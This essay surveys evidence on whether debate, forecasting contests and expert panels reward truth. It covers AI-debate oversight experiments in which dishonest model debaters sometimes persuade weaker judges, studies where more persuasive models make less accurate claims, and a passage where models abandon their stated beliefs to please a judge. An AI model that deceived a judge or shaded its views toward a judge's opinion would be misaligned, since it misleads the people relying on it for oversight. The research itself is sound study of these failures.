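Debaters tend to start believing the side they are assigned. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any average difference in belief between the two sides must have come from the assignment or from chance. At the start of each tournament, before the debaters knew the motions, the two groups had the same average beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group was on average more inclined than the other to believe its own side.

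One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. A high figure would help the team supporting the motion. Across all the motions, debaters who had to support the motion gave answers about 7 percentage points more favourable to it than their opponents' answers. They also thought it about 6 points more likely that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms.

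Accurate answers improved the debaters' chances of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they really believed. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not significantly reduce either gap. Nor did the debate itself bring the sides together. An hour of argument left a gap of about 5 points in factual beliefs and 8 points in confidence, although debaters could now think of more arguments for the other side. (In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters and experts also argued at length without converging much.)

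These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory experiments. Before the debate, the side debaters were assigned had no clear effect on which charities they gave money to. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, though not in their confidence. Still, a person with good judgment would not want their estimate of a survey result to depend on which side they were assigned.

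The scoring may even reward this bias. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side received higher marks. Conviction may have made them more persuasive, but they may also have already known more good arguments for that side.

### Why debate might favour the truth

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between models as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The case for expecting the truth to win goes roughly as follows:

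1. A lie is harder to defend than to refute.
2. An opponent who wants to win will therefore expose the errors in a false case.
3. The judge can follow the exchange well enough to see which side has the better case.
4. So honest debaters have an advantage, and the judge will usually pick the right answer.

The first premise is plausible for a lie like an invented alibi. The suspect has to keep the whole story consistent under questioning, while the prosecutor needs to find only one contradiction. But some lies take more work to refute than to tell. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one language model explain the right answer to a question while another argued for a common misconception. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, the second model replied that they can't because they have a unique immune system. That claim takes one sentence,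 but a convincing refutation needs evidence of sharks with tumours. The model acting as judge sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. The test was harsh, however, because Agarwal and Khanna told the honest model to stay neutral and gave it no chance to reply.

A complicated argument can be a problem even when debaters have unlimited replies. Suppose a false conclusion rests on two hundred steps, one of them faulty. The honest debater may be sure there is a mistake but unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is part of a theoretical effort to find debate rules that would provably lead a limited judge to the right verdict.

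The second premise fails when the opponent doesn't notice the error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed and defended a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and adding it made no difference. Similarly, two human teams that both believe a false statistic will leave it unchallenged.

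The third premise also failed in those two combinations. Once a critic had spoken, the judges checked the solution themselves less often and treated the critic's opinion as testimony instead of a claim to test. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides answer each other added no measurable benefit, so what helped here was an independent check, which doesn't require a debate.

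Letting the judge check facts does not always fix the problem, because the judge can check the wrong ones. In one experiment, language models debated questions about invented countries, such as whether a blockade had helped or harmed an economy. The judge had not read the descriptions of the countries, but could ask another model whether a statement was in them. Before the stronger of two judges, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two, and 5.3% with five. It never won with twenty checks, though that test covered only 39 debates.

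Some of the errors came from checking a detail. An honest debater stated that a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description confirmed the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker answered "no" and the honest side lost credibility. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and trusted the rest of the argument more as a result.

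### Debates about a hidden text

These counterexamples show that debate can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge, a person or another model, had not read it. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others questioned a single adviser who had read the story but argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

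| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges improved mostly from having an informed adviser, even one who was wrong half the time, and adding an opponent raised their scores another ten points. The AI judge improved little without an opponent.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. Debaters that won more often in a tournament also led judges to more accurate verdicts when they debated copies of themselves. But with single advisers, judges became less accurate as the advisers became more persuasive.

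The experiment gave the honest debater two advantages. A computer program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. The questions also had definite answers. Everyone who had read the story without a time limit had chosen the right answer and considered it unambiguous. The honest debater therefore usually had better passages to quote, and gained more than the opponent did from skill at choosing them. When human judges went wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had quoted poorly.

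Khan and colleagues point out that without the marked quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way of knowing. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has no text to quote from, and there is no answer that every informed reader accepts. The result is encouraging for disputes over what a contract or a medical record contains, but it's much weaker evidence about advice.

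### Contested claims and weaker judges

Later experiments used claims that people really dispute. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Reading and questioning two AI debaters raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, again wrong about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

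The paper's summary reports that people with mainstream views gained 15.2 points from debate and sceptics gained 4.7, both compared with consulting a single adviser. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant. Debate seems to have helped both groups about equally, since each gained about 7 points over its own first answers. The mainstream group's figure is larger mostly because the single adviser easily misled that group, making its answers considerably worse.

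In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also let the debating models cite reference sources, but gave them no privileged documents. They relied instead on the debaters being more capable than the judges, and chose scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. The improvement is substantial, but 57.6% is still not much better than a coin toss.

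Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A judge's initial knowledge evidently doesn't determine whether it will benefit from reading the debates.

Combining independent human judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly. When similar AI judges discussed a case, correct minorities switched to the wrong answer more often than incorrect minorities switched to the right one, even though the correct minorities had been more confident. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that in such discussions a dominant tone can sway the other judges, or that all the judges build on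 the first persuasive argument instead of starting again. Deliberation can therefore spread one judge's mistake to the whole panel.

Other evidence suggests that conversation gives true claims an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones. The difference appeared when people talked with the model but not when they received only a hint, perhaps because conversation exposes weak reasons. However, the difference was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, so it might shrink further as models become more persuasive.

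### Questions without an agreed answer

All these experiments needed an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did not use one in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, where models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each of four models the same questions repeatedly and in different words, and counted its consistent answer as its belief. The models then argued both for and against those beliefs, with another language model as the judge.

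All four models won more often when they defended positions they had said they believed. If those beliefs are usually sound, this offers hope that debate favours the better answer even on moral questions. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views, since language models learn from similar data. When different pairs of models debated the same question simultaneously, the judge sided with the same answer about 85% of the time, which suggests that its own opinion mattered more than who was arguing.

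For the quality ratings, a different AI judge compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed. It found the arguments that models made against their own beliefs clearer and more relevant. Scoring individual arguments would therefore have favoured debaters who argued against their beliefs, even though debaters who agreed with their side won more often.

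When Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side, the models often abandoned their stated belief if told that the judge held the opposite view. Assigning sides at least prevents this form of sycophancy. The second speaker also had a marked advantage when it could read the other debater's latest argument before replying.

Language models can also score speeches on a large scale, but they still score the quality of the speech. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 speeches that human annotators had already assessed. Raters gave the extent to which they agreed that each speech was a good opening speech for its side. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to text from older AI systems, so they evidently don't favour machine-written text as such. The best of these models also rated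 speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters.

This result is better evidence of persuasiveness than of judgment, because no opponent answered the speeches and the rating did not require anyone to check the facts. AI judges can also be inconsistent when they see both sides. In de Wynter and Yuan's debates, the human annotators chose a winner that didn't match their own scores for the arguments 27% of the time, and the AI judges did so 41% of the time.

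### Persuasion without an opponent

Most advice is closer to the single-adviser setup in these experiments than to a debate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) studied this kind of persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

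Additional training for persuasion increased the models' effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by as much as 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to present more information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. One plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of well-established ones.

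The conditions here differed from those in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, so the two findings may not conflict. Khan and colleagues' debaters faced an opponent who had read the same story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. The political models had no such opponent, and their listeners had no such check. Like the political models, Khan and colleagues' single advisers did more harm as they became more persuasive. However, the political study counted the model's false claims, while Khan and colleagues counted the judge's wrong verdicts. These can differ because a listener can reject a false claim or draw a wrong conclusion from true ones.

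### Winning debates and informing judges

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer that debater defended. Judge accuracy is the share in which the judge picks the right answer. The two measures can rank debaters in opposite orders, though people often treat a high win rate as a sign of a helpful debater. Determining whether the debates helped also requires knowing how accurate the judge was before them.

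Suppose Ana and Ben debate factual questions against the same opponents. Each argues for the right answer in half of their debates and the wrong answer in the other half. Without a debate, the judge would be right 65% of the time.

| | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Ben | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Ana's win rate is 70%, the average of 80% and 60%. The judge is right when she defends the truth and wins (80%) or defends a falsehood and loses (40%), so the judge's average accuracy is 60%. The same calculation for Ben gives 75%. Ana would finish well ahead in a tournament, but the judge is 5 points less accurate after her debates than with no debate, and 10 points more accurate after Ben's.

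Ranking debaters by win rate differs from ranking them by judge accuracy because every win raises a debater's win rate, but judge accuracy rises only when the winning answer is right and falls when it is false. When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, so win rate and judge accuracy rose together. The definition of a win doesn't guarantee the same result in other debates.

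Organisers can calculate a win rate from the verdicts alone, but to calculate judge accuracy they also need an answer key. Simulated trials with a hidden truth would supply one, though the cases would be invented. A debate on whether to ban anonymous posts online has no answer key, so the organisers would see only the win rates, where Ana leads by 20 points.

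## Accuracy in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions score predictions against what happens, so a confident manner or a flattering tone doesn't improve a competitor's score. If the scoring rewards competitors for stating what they believe, the winners are, luck aside, better forecasters than the losers.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself. The best-known rule for scoring it is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

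Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term of the last line doesn't depend on what the forecaster states. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects to score 0.24 by saying so and 0.40 by calling it certain.

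The term p(1 − p) also makes a raw score a poor measure of skill. The term is large for uncertain events and almost zero for near-certain ones, so a mediocre forecaster with easy questions can outscore an excellent one with hard questions. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

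Competitions compare forecasters on the same questions. One way to do this is to take each forecaster's score on a question and subtract the average score of everyone else who answered it. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) showed how to base payments on such differences while keeping the incentive to be honest. The incentive survives because forecasters cannot change what the others score, so subtracting that average doesn't change which answer is best for them.

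### When only the winner gets a prize

Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but most competitions give prizes or prestige to whoever finishes first, which can reward misreporting. Suppose you and a rival both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the rival reports 60%. If you also report 60%, you tie, which is worth half a win. If you report 61%, you win if the event happens, which you believe has a 60% chance. If ten rivals all report 60%, doing the same gives you a one-in-eleven share of the prize, while reporting 61% still gives you a 60% chance of winning it outright.

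A forecaster who disagrees with a rival can have an even stronger reason to exaggerate. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and a rival who thinks it is 90% likely and reports that. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. By reporting slightly more than 90%, they would win if it does happen, raising their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

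*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should usually push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Forecasters can therefore look overconfident in public even when their private beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that the things they think 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

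A longer contest makes it less attractive to exaggerate every forecast. Suppose you and an honest rival both believe 60% on each of a hundred unrelated questions. If you report 61% on all of them, you win only about 46% of the time. But if you report 61% on just one and 60% on the rest, you still win 60% of the time.

Some competitors choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf later described modelling both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. That takes skill, but it is partly skill at beating other forecasters, which doesn't help someone who wants to know who will win the game.

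Witkowski and colleagues, extending a paper of 2018, prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their repair is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters and one event, your chance of winning is

½ + ½ × (rival's Brier score − your Brier score)

Your chance of winning now depends on your own Brier score plus something you can't affect, so you again do best by reporting your honest forecast. In the first example, reporting 60% gives you a 50% chance of winning, while claiming certainty reduces it to 42%.

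The drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. If you say 90%, your rival says 60% and the event happens, you win only 57.5% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other design that encourages honest forecasts picks the more accurate forecaster more often. For many events, they run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. This version guarantees honesty only if learning how one event turned out would not change a forecaster's mind about the others, which rules out a contest of ten questions about the same election.

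Exaggeration does not always harm an organiser who mainly wants a good combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result in which a simple average was more accurate when forecasters exaggerated than when they were honest. This makes sense if each forecaster has only part of the evidence, because the honest average is then too cautious. But the best methods of combining forecasts correct for that caution, and they work better with honest forecasts.

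### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of specialists. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, the specialists had barely beaten chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock also found that better-known experts tended to forecast worse than obscure ones, which suggests that fame is a poor reason to trust an expert's predictions.

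Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a very large tournament on geopolitical questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes the project's advantage over a simple average of the crowd's forecasts to training people to avoid common errors of reasoning, having them work in teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and refining the formulas for combining forecasts. The win doesn't show how much each of these contributed, but it does show that people can forecast such events much better than Tetlock's earlier experts did.

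According to Witkowski and colleagues, the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and gave them a paid trip to a conference. Selecting people by rank includes some who were just lucky, and it creates the incentive to exaggerate described above. Neither problem means the skill isn't real, and superforecasters are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasters.

### People against machines in 2026

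The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting bots compete with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the professionals' forecasts, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions. Because the bots were chosen on one set of questions and tested on another, good luck on the first set could not raise their scores in the comparison.

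Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper. On a yes-or-no question, a team's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. If one team gave that outcome 60% and the other 49%, the first leads by about 20 points. The table shows the bots' average score against the professionals in each season when both competed.

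| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is like the difference between forecasts of 60% and 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring result, for example, was compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

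The professionals forecast better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the contest had only counted which side did better on each question, as an arena counts votes, the professionals would have won comfortably. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored 12 points below the professionals, presumably because the weak bots made the team's forecasts worse.

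The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, ranks people and bots individually in one table. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that by 20 August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

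A 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.72 when the event happens, far worse than a 50% forecast would. The 15% forecast may still have been reasonable, since events that deserve 15% should happen about one time in seven. Winning a Cup is also weak evidence of who forecasts best. Alexander compared the top ten of the spring Cup with the interim summer standings and found only two people and two AI systems in both.

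The third major comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, where a crowd or a betting market is already forecasting the same event. A program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no model had done before.

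ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. In October, Harford gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would score 68.9.

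The institute acknowledges a weakness in this comparison, which is that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. Comparing them requires a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. In FutureEval, both teams answered the same questions in the same weeks, so its near-tie is better evidence that the best AI systems have caught up.

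### Beating the price

For each ForecastBench question taken from a prediction platform, competitors see the platform's own probability, or price, from ten days before the forecast is due. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique from August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough settled questions did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

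The price seems to account for most of some models' performance. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 on these questions when given the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Two entries beat the market price before the correction: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it fair to consider these two without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark since 2024. The institute singled out Cassi because it had done so well on these questions, so its selection depended on the same scores that Dominus tested. However, the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. They may well have added information that the market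 price lacked, but no forecaster on the leaderboard has clearly shown that it can do this.

Matching a market is still an achievement, since a market combines many people's knowledge. But an adviser who mostly repeats the price adds little for a client who can look it up. The accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish a forecaster who reached 36% by reasoning from one who saw 36% on a website. Superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that it seemed "about right".

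Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, argues that the difference shows when a market overreacts. Its *Not So Fast* says that in a comparison on US interest-rate decisions, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts in response to prominent news and were right, whereas an AI that relies on market trackers will change its forecasts when the market moves. According to Harford, the AI did no better and no worse than the market on interest rates.

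Superforecasters had doubts about ForecastBench before any AI system matched them. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who gave early dates also thought the milestone would not mean much. They objected to the old human baseline and to the number of questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. They also thought that testing several AI systems every two weeks gave AI too many chances to pass, and one wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

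The last objection is the same problem Arena had with private testing, and it is sound for a single narrow win. But it can't easily explain why several systems reached a similar level at about the same time, or why the gap on FutureEval shrank from 20 points to almost nothing. The objection about data has weakened since February, because Cassi's system now also ranks above the superforecasters on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off political events.

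### From forecasts to decisions

There is a mathematical reason to expect accurate forecasts to improve some decisions. Suppose frost would destroy a crop worth 1, and covering the crop costs c, between 0 and 1. A grower who trusts a forecast that frost has probability q will cover the crop if c is less than q and leave it uncovered if c is more than q. If frost comes, a grower who left the crop uncovered has lost 1 − c more than necessary. If no frost comes, a grower who covered it has wasted c. When every value of c is equally likely, the average avoidable loss is (1 − q)²/2 with frost and q²/2 without it.

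These are half the Brier scores. Over many such decisions, the forecaster with the better Brier score therefore saves growers more money. But this assumes that each grower has two options, knows what each would cost, and cares only about money.

Betting and trading also meet these conditions, and they provide the most striking reports of forecasting skill leading to good decisions. One founder told Alexander that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, though founders whose systems lost money were presumably less likely to report their results. In Aristotle's terms, this skill is cleverness, because the trader's goal is fixed in advance.

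Direct evidence on whether good forecasters make or recommend better decisions outside forecasting competitions is hard to find. The closest evidence is on conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow from each option. About a year before Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November that AI systems were probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. This matters for advice because someone who asks whether to take a job wants to know what will happen if they take it, and skill at predicting elections does not guarantee a good answer.

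Skill may not carry over to every subject either. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes. AI solved one before the year ended. Some experts deny that this record shows a special weakness, and a single 5% forecast can't settle the question. Still, a client with a question about AI should probably not rely on a forecaster's record in other fields.

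### What accuracy leaves out

When a council is deciding whether to close a village school, a good forecaster can estimate how many pupils the school will have in five years and how much closing it would save. A forecasting contest would score both estimates, but somebody else would have to write the questions. If nobody thought to ask whether the younger children could get to the next school safely, even the most accurate forecaster might never mention it. Good Judgment similarly complains that ForecastBench does not test the work of formulating the right questions.

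The forecasting contest also wouldn't reward anyone for suggesting that the school share a head teacher with its neighbour, which might be better than closing it or leaving it as it is. Even if everyone agreed on every forecast, the council would still have to decide how much money a village should give up to keep its school.

Some events are too rare for a contest to measure reliably how well people forecast them. Suppose fifty dams each have a 1% chance of failing this year, independently of one another. One forecaster correctly says 1% for each, while another says 0.1%. There is about a 60% chance that no dam will fail, in which case the second forecaster wins despite underestimating the danger tenfold. The difference between 1% and 0.1% may well determine whether a dam is worth repairing. A proper scoring rule favours the better forecaster on average, but fifty questions about events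 this rare are too few for the better forecaster to win reliably.

Other events are too distant for forecasts of them to be checked soon. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, depending on the wording. Their agreement is encouraging, but it is evidence of reliability, not accuracy. Both systems may have used the same articles, and nobody can check the answer for fourteen years.

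A score also doesn't measure how forecasting benefits the people who do it. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because in both cases the user misses out on the thinking. Tetlock and two colleagues found that participating in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, a benefit that people who only read the final probability presumably wouldn't get. A council that has to live with its decision may gain more from an afternoon spent arguing over the school's future than from a slightly better estimate of the school's enrolment.

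Accepting a forecast may not settle what to do. Alexander also asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal to which Alexander's movement had devoted much of its money and energy. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Alexander doubted that the systems were reliable on such an unusual question and did not give up hope. But someone who completely trusted both numbers could also have kept working toward the treaty, if they thought it important enough to justify pursuing a one-in-a-hundred chance.

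## Expert panels that rate advice

No event will show whether the village council was right to keep its school, but the council could ask people who have run schools to pick the best of the advice it received. The hope is that these experts will catch mistakes the public misses and won't be swayed by a warm tone or neat headings. There is little direct evidence that experts resist style, and some evidence that it sways them.

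### Choosing and blinding the raters

Organisers define "expert" in very different ways. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of AI models on professional work. The company recruited people with at least four years' experience in the occupation (14 on average), who also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, used a looser standard for expertise in a study of advice on self-discipline. They recruited raters on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and relied on people's own reports that they worked as teachers, therapists, personal trainers, career coaches, human resources staff or similar. These jobs involve advising people, and the paper calls the raters experts "although they may not technically be".

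Organisers usually hide who wrote each answer because a label can change the verdict. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, found this with 285 lay American adults. The same AI-style advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality when it was labelled as coming from a financial planner than when it had no label.

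Removing the label doesn't always hide the author. OpenAI took the models' names out of the file names, but its own models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. In the self-discipline study, raters identified about one in five human comments as AI, but they identified AI answers as AI far more often.

The panel can choose the better answer (a forced choice) or score each one with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A forced choice lets raters weigh everything at once, but the verdict alone doesn't show what they weighed. A rubric, such as the Berlin wisdom criteria, makes the weights public but fixes them in advance.

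### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often just because both favor the same verdict, whatever they are rating. Suppose two doctors each read 100 AI answers to patients and mark each one safe or unsafe.

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 82 | 8 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers. But each doctor marked 90 answers safe, and if both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

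κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so these doctors agreed barely more than chance would predict. They agreed on two of the 18 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. If each had marked half the answers safe, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

In GDPval, two professionals judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time on whether the model's work or the human's was better. If one called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct this figure for chance because they considered kappa and similar statistics less suitable for three-level scores, though weighted versions of kappa exist for such scores. If the model won half of the comparisons and there were no ties, 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. The true kappa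 is probably lower because the average includes weak models, for which chance agreement is higher. GPT-4o, for example, won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and graders voting at random in that proportion would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance must account for some of it too.

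### Reddit advice against AI advice

Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they compared the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment, and answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each of the 161 raters read two posts with their answers. For each post, they scored the four answers on six qualities and then ranked them twice, without ties, once by overall effectiveness and once by how much someone would gain from following the advice for several months.

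Both models ranked clearly above both Reddit comments, and the gap widened when the raters considered the long term. GPT-5 was newer and better on general benchmarks, but the raters ranked GPT-4o about level with it overall and scored GPT-4o slightly higher on every quality except sycophancy.

The median rater finished in about 21 minutes, or less than three minutes for each of the eight answers. GDPval's professionals spent more than an hour on each comparison. The Reddit result is therefore closer to professional advisers' first impressions. The long-term ranking was a prediction, since nobody in the study followed the advice.

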